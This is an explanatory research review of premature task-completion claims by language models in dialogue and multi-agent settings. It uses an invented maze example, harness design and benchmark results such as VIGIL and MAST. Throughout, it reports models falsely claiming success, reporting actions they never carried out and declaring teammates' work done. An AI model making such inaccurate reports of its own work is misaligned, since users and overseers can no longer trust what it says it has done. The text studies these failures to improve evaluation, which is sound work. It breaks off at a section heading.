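# Premature claims of task completion by language models in dialogue, and their effect on measured collaboration

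## How two agents share a task in dialogue and how the dialogue ends

Language models now do much of their work in conversation with a person, another model, or a model that plays a person. When the conversation has a task, one participant eventually declares it finished. A completion claim is any message or action by which a model presents the task as finished, and it is premature if the task is not done. Premature claims are a problem for researchers who measure how well models collaborate, because what the models say about their own progress can affect when the dialogue ends and sometimes how it is scored.

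In a small invented example, models A and B have to walk through a maze of four rows and four columns, from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each has a map with half the cells blanked out, so they have to tell each other what they see, and they move only when both agree. The shortest route takes six moves. They go right twice. A then proposes going down, and B replies, "Agreed, down. We have reached the goal." They are in the second row and third column, still three moves from the goal.

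B's false announcement can lower or raise the measured score, depending on how the experiment ends and scores dialogues. If the software ends the dialogue when B announces completion, the run counts as a failure, although the pair had made no wrong move and might well have walked the last three cells. If the announcement doesn't end the dialogue and somebody scores the conversation by reading it, that reader may believe B's claim and count the run as a success, although nobody reached the goal.

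### The parts of the experiment

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, for instance by looking up a customer record. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its software together. A turn is one agent's opportunity to act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, uses a formal model in which only one party acts at a time and each turn holds either a message or a tool call (a request to run a function). The transcript is the complete record of a run, including messages, tool calls and the results of those calls.

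The harness is the software that passes messages between the agents, applies the stopping rule and stores the transcript. The task state is the set of facts that decide whether the task is done, such as a position in a maze or a record in a database. A completion claim is a statement about the task state, and it can be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

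A premature claim of completion is easier to catch when the task state is recorded outside the dialogue. In *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) kept the state in a database that changes only when the agent calls a function. Each task has only one correct final database, and a program compares the agent's result with it. A free conversation about a maze leaves no such record, because the position is whatever the two agents have agreed so far, in their own words and coordinates. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Collaboration Gap*, a maze experiment in which 32 models worked alone and in pairs, with each partner seeing only part of the map. They therefore used a grader, a language model that reads a transcript and extracts or judges the result. (Anthropic uses "grader" for any scoring logic, including plain code.) If the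 grader only extracts the agreed moves, a program can test them against the real maze, but a grader that judges success has the agents' own claims among its evidence and may be misled by them.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a dialogue. In τ-bench, it follows written instructions. In one task it plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated user sees the conversation but not the agent's exchanges with the database, so when the agent writes that the return has gone through, the simulated user cannot check whether it has.

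### Who can stop the dialogue

A completion phrase is a string that agents are instructed to say at the end of a task, and the harness stops the dialogue when one of them says it. Davidson and colleagues called their game "ACTI" and told both agents to say "ACTI!" after reaching the goal. Either agent could therefore end the dialogue by saying the phrase. The instructions also stated that the game ends when the agents reach the goal or step into a wall, but the harness had no record of position and could only detect the phrase and count turns.

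An agent that works alone usually ends a task by calling a "done" function or writing a final report. When Davidson and colleagues had models solve mazes solo, each model proposed a route, was asked once to review it, and submitted a final answer. The agent decides by itself when to stop, with no partner to object, although a request to review gives it one chance to reconsider.

In τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, the simulated user ends the episode by emitting a fixed stop marker, and evaluation follows at once. This is a weak safeguard against an agent ending the task early, because the simulated user relies on what the agent has told it. A false "your return is complete" can therefore cut the run short. The score is better protected because it comes mainly from the database, which a false claim does not change. The agent's messages affect the score only in that they must contain certain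 facts, such as the size of a refund.

Barres and colleagues gave the simulated user some ability to check the result for itself. In their telephone-support tasks, it has a mock phone with functions for reading its status and changing its settings, so it can check whether mobile data works before ending the conversation. They report an error rate of 16 percent for this simulated user, with 6 percent critical errors, compared with 40 and 12 percent in the retail tasks from τ-bench. These figures cover all types of error and don't include a separate rate for conversations that ended badly.

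A simulated user could also end a conversation too early by treating its own consent as the end of the task. Suppose the agent describes a return and asks the user to confirm it, as the shop's policy requires. If the user replies "yes" and adds the stop marker to the same message, the conversation ends before the agent can process the return. In this case, the premature claim of completion comes from the user.

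A turn limit usually backs up these rules. Davidson and colleagues set theirs at 50 turns. The experimenters choose the limit in advance, so no participant in the dialogue controls it. The limit also ends dialogues in which neither agent has claimed that the task is complete, so a run that reaches it may be unfinished, or the agents may have finished the task much earlier without saying so.

The harness could also check the task state and stop the dialogue as soon as the goal is met. τ²-Bench already has suitable tests. For a customer without phone service, one function tests whether the service status is "connected". Barres and colleagues apply such tests to the final state, after the dialogue has ended, but a harness could run them after every turn. The agents could then end the dialogue only by completing the task, not by claiming to have done so. This method requires a task state that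 a program can read, and two models talking freely about a maze do not produce one.

### The double role of the completion phrase

A completion phrase states that the task is done and also ends the episode, so no one can then dispute the statement within it. It differs from a remark such as "we are at the goal", which leaves the dialogue open, and from hanging up a telephone, which ends a call without asserting anything.

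An agent can correct its partner's other false statements during the dialogue. In one transcript from Davidson and colleagues, gemini-2.5-flash misread an open cell on its own map as a wall. Its partner, grok-3-mini, pointed out that the map it had shared showed a path there, and gemini-2.5-flash took the statement back. The correction took two turns. B's mistake in the invented maze is no worse, and A may well have a map with the goal marked in the bottom right corner. A could answer that they have three moves to go if B's words were only a remark, but the completion phrase ends the dialogue before A can reply.

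Oddly, both agents must agree to each step through the maze, but only one has to agree to end the game.

A harness that ends the dialogue when a string search finds the phrase in a message does not distinguish using the phrase from mentioning it. An agent that writes "Three more moves and we can say ACTI!" is correctly stating that the task is unfinished, but the harness would stop the dialogue anyway. The transcript would then show an early ending without a false claim of completion.

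### Why finishing a joint task takes two

People rarely end joint work on one party's word, and two older bodies of theory address why. The first concerns grounding, the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. They write, "It takes both phases for a contribution to be complete." The evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting next turn or continued attention. Both parties must believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

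A harness that stops the dialogue at the completion phrase leaves the other agent no turn in which to accept it. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the first agent has presented an utterance but has not yet made a contribution, which also requires an acceptance phase.

They use "acceptance" to mean only evidence of understanding, which even a flat denial can provide. In one of their examples, a speaker asks whether the other knew that mother had been drinking, and the other replies that she hadn't been drinking at all. The reply rejects the claim but shows perfect understanding of it. Grounding explains why A needs a next turn, but not why A should have a say in whether the task is done.

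*Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) argues that when both parties are autonomous, each deliberates whether to accept or reject what the other puts forward, so a speaker cannot assume acceptance. In the problem-solving conversations Walker examined, people often did not explicitly indicate acceptance or rejection, and the speaker had to infer it. A partner's silence is therefore ambiguous even when the partner could have replied, and it carries no information when the harness imposes it.

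The account that bears most directly on endings is the theory of joint intention. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, start from two drivers in convoy, one leading until the other knows the way home. Suppose each merely intends to do their part. The follower, on recognising the road, has then achieved the goal as far as they are concerned and may pull over to enjoy the scenery, leaving the leader to guess what happened. Real convoys do better, because the follower signals. Levesque and colleagues build that duty into the definition of a joint persistent goal. In slightly simplified notation, agents x and y have such a goal p, for a reason q, when

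JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MB stands for mutual belief, MG for a mutual goal, and □¬p for "p will never be true". In the formula, both agents believe that p is not yet true and want it to become true. They stay committed, at least weakly, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for wanting it no longer holds. The weak mutual goal, WMG, allows for private discoveries. An agent that privately concludes p has been achieved no longer has to pursue p, but it must want to make the achievement mutually believed. Levesque and colleagues prove that this replacement commitment lasts until the mutual belief exists.

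On this account, B acted properly when it told its partner that the goal was reached. B believed this, and the theory requires an agent to share such a belief whether or not it is true. The harness departs from the theory by treating one agent's announcement as mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agents can always arrive at the correct mutual belief, but a rule that ends the conversation at the first claim removes that possibility.

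Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Confirmations and Joint Action*, use the same idea to explain why people confirm things so constantly when they do a task together by conversation. The confirmations serve their joint intention to do the task. *Preliminaries to a Collaborative Model of Dialog* applies the idea to the conversation itself. Both parties are responsible for keeping a dialogue going, which is why listeners ask for clarification instead of walking away.

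The practical point holds even if language models have no intentions and do not resemble the theory's idealised agents, which have consistent beliefs and perfect insight into them. A's reply is worth having because A has the other half of the map. But under the theory the dialogue can still end before the goal is reached, because a second agent can catch only the errors it can see. If A had also misread its map and agreed with B, the pair would have had their mutual belief and the joint commitment would have lapsed, even though they were still three moves from the goal.

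### Done or not done, claimed or not claimed

Whether the task is done and whether an agent has claimed so are separate facts, which gives four cases.

| | An agent claims completion | No agent claims completion |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | Correct claim | Missed ending, if nobody claims it before the run stops |
| Task not done | Premature claim | Work in progress, or an unfinished run once the dialogue stops |

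The table describes a single moment, and a run can pass through several of its cells. What happens after B's premature claim depends on the stopping rule. If the harness lets A and B continue and they make the remaining three moves, the run still ends in success. If the harness stops them, the claim becomes a false success, meaning a failed run whose agent reports success. The stop is also a truncation, meaning it cuts short a dialogue that might still have succeeded.

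Agents can also make the less noticeable error of reaching the goal but not declaring the task complete. If the dialogue ends only when an agent uses a completion phrase, they then keep talking until the turn limit. This wastes turns but does not lower a score based only on the final task state, unless the agents move away from the goal before the dialogue ends.

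## Finishing a task and reporting it finished, measured separately

A premature claim can take at least five forms. The first four examples come from the invented maze, where A and B are three moves from the goal, and the last comes from a shop's customer service.

- An agent announces success: "We have reached the goal."
- An agent uses the completion phrase in anticipation: "Down, down, right and we're there. ACTI!"
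- An agent narrates moves that the pair never agreed: "We then went down twice and right, which put us on the goal."
- An agent writes its partner's consent: A proposes the last three moves and adds, in the same message, that B agrees to them.
- An agent reports an action that it did not carry out: "Your return is complete," although it never called the function that processes returns.

There is little evidence that models use the completion phrase in anticipation, invent moves or invent consent. Davidson and colleagues come closest to providing it. They write that command-a, a model from the company Cohere, sometimes used the phrase prematurely "when hallucinating about a successful outcome", and elsewhere that command-a and command-r tended to hallucinate "about being able to use" it. These descriptions would fit a model that imagined the last few moves, but also one that misread its position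 or spoke a turn early. Davidson and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and the sample dialogues in their appendix illustrate other behaviours, such as backtracking and settling a disagreement.

The nearest documented case to invented consent is a milder failure in ChatDev, a system in which language models play the staff of a software company. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent playing the chief product officer ended a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement, though it did not make up that agreement.

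### A household test with a compulsory report

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built VIGIL, a test made of 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, where a simulator holds the true task state. They compared 20 models and examined ten closely. VIGIL tests single agents, so it cannot show whether a partner would have believed a false claim or objected to it.

At each step the agent receives one picture from its own viewpoint, the instruction, and up to 20 turns of its own history. It can move, look up or down, act on whatever is at a chosen point in the picture, or report. The agent gets no feedback on whether an action worked, so if it tries to switch on a lamp, it has to judge from the next picture whether the lamp is on. Chen and colleagues withheld feedback because an agent that received a success signal could report correctly just by repeating it.

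The episodes divide equally among eight kinds of task. In the four simplest, the agent must click on a visible object, walk up to one, find one that is out of sight, or identify an object's state (open or closed, on or off). The other four combine these skills. For example, the agent may have to find a cupboard and open it, or move an obstacle before reaching something.

Only a report lets the agent end an episode itself. Otherwise the episode runs until the agent has used up its steps, between 5 and 40 depending on the task, or has made too many invalid actions. The report carries a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", and a short justification. A program compares the status with the hidden state of the simulator and computes two scores:

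W = 1 if s ⊨ G, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if s ⊨ G, the last action is a report, and the report matches s, and 0 otherwise

Here, s is the state of the simulated home at the end of the episode and G is the goal condition, so W records whether the agent reached the goal state. B also requires a correct report. When the task is only to identify an object's state, W requires the object to be in view at the end, and B also requires the right label. B cannot exceed W, and the gap between their averages is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal state but did not correctly report it.

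### Two models with the same W

Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance, reached the goal state in 40.4 percent of episodes, and the open-weight model InternVL3.5-38B did so in 39.9 percent. They would score about the same on a test that measured only the final state. But Doubao's B is 37.1 percent and InternVL's is 17.4 percent, a difference of 19.7 points.

Nearly all of that difference comes from missing reports. Doubao reached the goal in 404 episodes and failed to report it in 17 of them, while InternVL reached it in 399 and failed to report it in 201. Missing reports therefore account for 184 of the 197 episodes that separate the two models on B. Of the remaining 13, 8 come from wrong reports and 5 from InternVL's slightly lower W.

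InternVL mostly kept navigating after reaching the goal. Even when the task was just to click on a visible object, it succeeded in 79.2 percent of episodes but correctly reported success in 16.0 percent. Slow reporting doesn't explain the gap, because when the ten models reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal, depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues also rescored the recorded runs as if each had ended with a report of "success". This raised InternVL's B from 17.4 to 29.1 percent. The 10.8 points still missing come from episodes in which the model had the object in view and needed to name the object's state, where "success" is never the right answer. The rule also raised B for Qwen3-VL-32B, another model that often failed to report, but lowered it for the other eight models.

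A higher W does not guarantee a higher B either. Qwen3-VL-32B comes in a standard version and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before acting. The thinking version reached the goal less often (a W of 30.7 against 39.2 percent) but had a higher B (26.4 against 18.9 percent).

### False reports and missed endings

Among the ten models, GPT-5.4 made a false report in 54.0 percent of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9 percent, whereas InternVL ran out of steps without reporting in 66.1 percent. All three figures are shares of the full 1,000 episodes, and they should be used with care as rates of premature claims or missed endings.

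InternVL did not report success in 661 episodes, and in most of these it had not reached the goal. In the other 201, it had reached the goal but did not report it. These missed endings make up 20.1 percent of all episodes and 50.4 percent of those in which it could have reported success.

The false reports include any status that does not match the hidden state, not just false claims of success. In one episode, the agent had to say whether a microwave was open or closed. Doubao reported "open", although the microwave was shut and in plain view. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave, moved forward and reported "closed". That answer was right, but it still counted as a false report because the microwave was no longer in view.

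Counting only explicit reports of success in unfinished tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 made 650 premature claims, Doubao made 353 and GPT-5.4 made 302. Such claims cannot widen the gap between W and B, because they occur in episodes where both scores are already 0. Doubao's small gap therefore does not show that it judges well when a task is done. An agent that honestly reports "fail" also gets 0 on both scores, so it gains nothing on B by avoiding a false claim.

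For each of the ten models, between 65 and 88 percent of false success reports came at exactly zero progress. Chen and colleagues measured progress from 0 to 1, using factors such as the distance to the target and whether the object had changed state, so at zero the agent had come no closer and had changed nothing relevant. False success reports above 0.75 were rare or absent. B's mistake in the invented maze, made halfway along the route, would therefore be unusual in VIGIL.

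An agent that made zero progress may still have acted, since an attempted action can fail without changing anything. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for a premature report of completion but cannot decide between them. The agent may have misjudged the state of the task, or it may have reported completion as a default way to stop, regardless of what it had seen.

### What feedback about actions changed

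An agent that keeps bumping into furniture may use up its steps before it can finish or report, so navigation problems could cause some of the reporting failures. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran the ten models with two extra signals after each action. One indicated that an object was too far away to act on, and the other that the agent's path was blocked. Neither signal indicated whether the task was done.

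Four models improved a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already had the highest scores, gained 13.9 points on W and 13.0 on B, and Doubao gained 12.1 and 12.6. Qwen3.5-27B gained about as much. Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.0 points on W but 12.1 on B, so the signals also led it to report correctly in some episodes where it would have reached the goal anyway.

The signals helped the models with the most lopsided profiles much less than the others. GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points on W and 2.3 on B, but it still made false reports in more than half of all episodes. InternVL navigated better, hitting obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but its W did not rise and its rate of unreported episodes hardly changed.

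Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most in its reporting. Its false reports fell by 23.0 points and its average episode grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps, but its score, B, rose by only 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as false reports turning into missing ones. That explains only part of the fall, because episodes that ran out of steps without a report rose by only 8.5 points. The rest of the fall must have come from episodes that ended in other ways, such as with an honest report of failure or too many invalid actions.

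The profiles do not seem to depend much on the prompt's exact wording, at least for open-weight models. The standard prompt contains two warnings against claiming success just because a scene looks right. When Chen and colleagues removed them for 20 open-weight configurations, W moved by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8. They did not run this check on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4, the two models with the highest rates of false reports among the ten.

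Requiring a report may cause some errors, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, had the object in view in 94.4 percent of the episodes that asked for its state, but scored a B of zero on them. It answered only "success" or "fail", never "open", "closed", "on" or "off". It scored zero because it didn't follow the report format, so the score is little evidence of whether it could see the object's state.

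### Premature claims in groups

There is much less evidence from groups of agents. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game, where they had to gather materials, make things and fight monsters together. The agents could not see each other's observations or past actions and coordinated by chat. A script checked the game to decide whether the team had succeeded.

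Shu and colleagues inspected the messages that one model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote in 100 tasks and sorted 61 communication errors into six types. Seven of the errors, or 11.5 percent, were premature completion, defined as "unilaterally declaring the task finished before critical final steps are verified". In their example, an agent announced that all seven pieces of jewellery were finished before there was any sign that the agent responsible for the rings had acted. The speaker had counted a teammate's work as done, an error similar to the invented moves in the maze.

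Some errors similar to premature completion claims fall into other categories. A false statement that a process is ready counts as a factual error (nine cases). The largest category, stale or redundant talk (23 cases), includes failures to notice that something is already done. For example, one agent asked for sticks to make a staff that the wizard had crafted in the previous round.

Cemri and colleagues provide a larger set of failures. They developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, and applied it to 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. In the October 2025 version of their paper, premature termination accounts for 6.2 percent of the failures. Unawareness of termination conditions, where an agent fails to recognise that the task is complete, is twice as common at 12.4 percent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same percentages, to the decimal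 point, as rates for its own agents, which suggests that the figures were copied from MAST rather than measured again.

Premature termination in MAST differs from a premature claim of completion, because an agent can stop early without saying that the task is done, or falsely say that it is done while the conversation continues. Some false claims probably fall under incorrect verification (9.1 percent of failures), where an agent approves a faulty result.

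The boundaries between the categories are also hard for language models to apply. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) had models assign MAST categories to transcripts and compared their answers with the reference labels. Several open-weight models scored between 14 and 38 out of 100 on F1, which rewards finding the right labels and penalises adding wrong ones.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

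AgentWorld's 11.5 percent looks higher than MAST's 6.2 percent and far lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 65.0 percent in VIGIL. None of these comparisons tells us which agents make premature claims more often, because the percentages have different denominators:

share of failures = premature claims / all recorded errors

rate per dialogue = dialogues with a premature claim / all dialogues

rate per claim = premature claims / all completion claims

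An error type's share of all errors depends on how many other errors the agents make and how finely the researchers divide them. Seven of AgentWorld's 61 errors were idle chatter, such as offers of help without any useful detail. Without the chatter, premature completion would have risen from 11.5 to 13.0 percent of errors, with no additional false claims. The seven premature completion messages affected at most 7 of the 100 tasks. They made up about 0.6 percent of all messages, since Gemini 3 Flash teams sent about 11 messages per task.

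MAST's percentages are likewise shares of failure labels, and the 14 categories add up to 100 percent. One transcript can carry several labels, as Hou and colleagues stress, because one error often leads to others. The 6.2 percent for premature termination is therefore a share of labels, not of runs. The share of runs that ended prematurely could be about twice as high if the average run had two labels, or lower if many runs had none.

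Some studies leave out successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes "premature consensus" among its categories but covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often agents agreed too early and still got the right answer.

VIGIL shows how much the choice matters even when the agents, tasks and scoring rules stay the same. The table expresses the same false success reports in three ways, using counts from Chen and colleagues.

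| Model | Share of all 1,000 episodes | Share of episodes that missed the goal | Approximate share of success reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0% | 86.9% | 81% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 35.3% | 59.2% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 42.7% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.5% | 53.2% | 33% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 4.9% | 8.2% | 32% |

The last column is approximate because its correct success reports come only from tasks where "success" is the right answer, while a few of the false success reports may come from other tasks.

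GPT-5.4 made fewer premature claims per episode than Doubao, but a larger share of its success reports were false. Someone deciding whether to trust a report of success needs to know the share that are false. InternVL made few premature claims per episode because it seldom claimed success. When it did, it was wrong about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model on both W and B.

Davidson and colleagues do not report what share of the maze dialogues a premature "ACTI!" cut short. That figure would be the most useful one for the maze experiment, and the percentages from VIGIL, AgentWorld and MAST cannot substitute for it.

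## Why models declare completion too early

Davidson and colleagues attribute the early use of "ACTI!" by Cohere's models to hallucination. Hallucination describes the mistake but doesn't explain why a model makes it, or why it stood out in Cohere's models. There are six plausible, more specific causes, and several could operate in the same dialogue.

### Answering before the information is in

A model may answer before it has all the facts and guess the rest. In the invented maze, B would do this if it assumed that a cell missing from its map was open and announced the goal on that basis.

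In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first posted in May 2025, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split instructions from existing tests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, it may give three hours instead of the correct five.

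A language model sorted each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt. The software scored every answer attempt and ended the conversation when one was correct or the simulated user had no pieces left. An answer attempt resembles a completion claim because it offers a full solution, but a model can present that solution as a draft without saying the task is done.

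Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored on average 39 percent lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, they scored about 95 percent as high as with the whole instruction, so rewording the instruction did little harm.

In the maths and Python tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer later also scored higher:

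| Position of the first answer attempt in the conversation | Average score of 15 models | Score of Cohere's Command A |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 | 38.0 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 | 56.5 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 | 73.5 |

In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn, which left too little variation to analyse.

Laban and colleagues suspect that early answers contain wrong assumptions, which conflict with what the user says later. The table fits that explanation but shows only a correlation, because nobody controlled when the models answered. A problem that is hard for a model may cause both an early guess and a wrong final answer.

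The stopping rule may also have produced part of the pattern. A correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct first attempt always comes in the last turn. If Laban and colleagues measured timing against the turns that took place, all those successes fall into the latest group, even if the model had received little information before it answered. The scoring, however, favored early answers, because each conversation was scored by its best attempt and models that answered early got more attempts. Laban and colleagues ran every problem ten times with each model, so comparing early and late runs of the same problem would at least remove differences in difficulty.

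Command A, one of the models that said "ACTI!" too soon in the maze, performed 40 percent worse when instructions came in pieces, which is about the average drop. A general weakness in conversations of that kind therefore doesn't explain why Cohere's models stood out.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, came closer to a causal test by training five open-weight models to wait. In the training conversations, the model asked for missing facts or held back, and answered only after receiving the last piece of information. On maths problems revealed in pieces, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7 to 55.6 percent. A second stage trained the model's final answer to match what the same model would write if it had received everything in one message. Accuracy then reached 71.7 percent, about the same as the original model's 71.5 percent with all the pieces in one message.

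The first stage also trained the models on correct final answers, so waiting may not explain all of the 10.9-point gain. The second stage added 16.1 points, although it gave no training signal on the earlier replies. Much of the problem therefore seems to be combining scattered facts at the end, not just answering too soon.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec tried four ways of delaying a model's answers without further training, such as telling the model to wait or having a second model judge whether the first was ready to answer. These helped little or made results worse. This suggests that early answers were not the main cause of failure, though the methods may have blocked the wrong answers.

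Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and measured a 33 percent loss in accuracy, down from 39. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The article doesn't report when these models first attempted an answer, so it is unclear whether they improved by waiting longer.

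### Rewards for the next reply

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which strengthens the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this training usually rewards each reply separately. A reply that looks finished can then receive a higher reward than a question, even if the question would have led to a better result a few turns later.

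In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies complete code but assumes that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. Another reply asks what the user prefers. A judge that scored helpfulness favoured the complete code, although it was wrong for this user.

Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for a reply m is

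MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

Here, h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal and f is the turns that follow. R* scores the whole conversation by adding task success to a rating of how engaging the conversation is, then subtracting a penalty for length. E is the average over possible continuations, which Wu and colleagues estimated by letting the model continue for a few turns with a simulated user. The length penalty could favour an early ending, so the other two terms have to outweigh it.

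They trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Task scores rose by 18.5 percent on average and interactivity ratings by 46.3 percent. These are relative gains, and the absolute ones are smaller. Accuracy on hard maths problems, for instance, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent.

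The best evidence for the argument is a comparison of rewards on a document-editing task. Rewards that covered the next one to three turns produced better results than immediate rewards, even when the immediate reward also included task success, length and engagement. How many future turns the reward covers therefore affects how well a model collaborates.

After the training, the model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions in a separate question-answering test, up from 16 percent. But it answered only 72 percent of clear questions directly, down from 90 percent, so part of the increase came from asking more often whether or not a question was ambiguous.

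Wu and colleagues did not count premature claims of completion, so the link to such claims is an inference. Running the maze with a model before and after this training would test that link. Next-turn rewards are also so common that they are unlikely to explain on their own why only some models in the maze said "ACTI!" too early.

In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise how developers build and evaluate agents. Tests that score only the final output favour agents that deliver a polished result before the user has worked out what they want. In one of their cases, an agent technically does what a data scientist asked by delivering a full report with hundreds of lines of code, but the data scientist overlooks the wrong assumptions in it.

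In Shen and colleagues' experiment, however, agents often carried on past their best plan, which one would not expect if training simply made models rush to finish. The agents planned trips with a simulated user who had additional preferences, and either side could end the exchange when it judged the task done. The plans improved for about five rounds and then levelled off. In the simpler of two set-ups, GPT-4o's final plans scored 0.479 on average, below both the best versions it had reached along the way (0.507) and the plans it made alone (0.518). The researchers found that collaborating agents tended to get stuck in loops.

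### Planned moves treated as made

In a free conversation about a maze, a plan can look almost the same as a record of past moves. "Down, down, right" is a proposal until the partner agrees, and part of the route afterwards. A model that confuses the two will place itself at the goal while it is still three moves away, and its claim to have finished will follow logically from that mistaken position.

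Laban and colleagues found that models also hold on to their earlier answers after new information has made them wrong. In four of the tasks, solutions grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300 percent longer than when the models received all the instructions at once. Even the correct Python programs were 27 percent longer. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to discard their earlier assumptions.

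The models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In a task where the user supplied new documents at every turn, summaries written at the eighth turn drew 20 percent of their citations from the newest documents, 13 percent from the first ones, and only 8 percent from those supplied at the second turn. In a maze, a similar pattern could make a model fail to account for a move its partner had rejected halfway through the conversation.

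When the simulated user repeated at each turn everything it had said so far, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same pieces in a single message. Forgetting what the user said can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

None of these tasks involved a position that changes with each move. A direct test would have the harness print the true position after every agreed step. If premature claims continued at the same rate, losing track of the position could not be their main cause. The milder feedback in VIGIL sharply reduced false reports by Claude Sonnet 4 but not by GPT-5.4.

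### Urgent prompts and prominent closing phrases

The instructions might encourage early claims. A prompt may stress speed, or make the completion phrase so prominent that a model uses it as soon as the end seems near. In the maze, "ACTI" was both the name of the game and the phrase that ended it. Davidson and colleagues didn't compare wordings in a controlled way, so we can't tell from their results whether this mattered. If it did, the models must also have differed in how strongly they responded, because the others worked under the same rule.

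Several experiments have tested wording meant to prevent early answers, with small effects. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with Python scores improving by 6.7 points and scores on tasks that required function calls falling by 6.0.

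In Wu and colleagues' study, prompting the model to ask questions raised its maths accuracy from 11.0 to 12.5 percent but also made it ask unnecessary questions. In VIGIL, removing the warnings against reporting success too early barely changed the scores of open-weight models.

These results don't rule out urgency as a cause. A model might ignore advice to wait and still respond to pressure to finish. Explicit instructions to make false statements can induce models to make them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to comply with system prompts instructing it to assert things it knows to be false. An instruction to finish quickly is much weaker than an explicit instruction to say something false.

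Researchers could test whether urgency contributes to premature claims by running the same pairs of models on the same mazes with a neutral prompt and with one that tells them to hurry, then counting the premature claims under each. A third prompt could replace "ACTI!" with an ordinary phrase that appears only once in the instructions.

### Partners who agree too readily

An agreeable partner fails to correct the first false claim of completion, although it doesn't cause it. This failure matters only if the dialogue continues after the claim, as it does after a plain remark but not after the completion phrase. If B remarks that they have reached the goal and A agrees, either of them may end the dialogue by saying the completion phrase in the next turn.

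Some anecdotal evidence suggests that models agree too easily. One participant in the CollabLLM user study complained that the original Llama model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", though the complaint was about a shared writing task, not a false claim of completion. Partners do sometimes object. In the maze, when gemini-2.5-flash misread its map, grok-3-mini corrected it.

An experiment by Laban and colleagues gives some idea of how much an objection can help. Their simulated user normally just supplied the next piece of the instruction, even after a wrong answer. When the user instead finished by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and repeating all the pieces, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. Either the full restatement or the extra attempt could account for the gain, rather than the objection. The score also stayed well below 90.9, which suggests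 that a late correction doesn't undo all the damage from earlier mistakes.

A cleaner test would pair each model with a scripted partner. The partner would accept every statement in half of the runs and, in the other half, challenge any claim about the position that the agreed moves did not support.

### False reports learned in training

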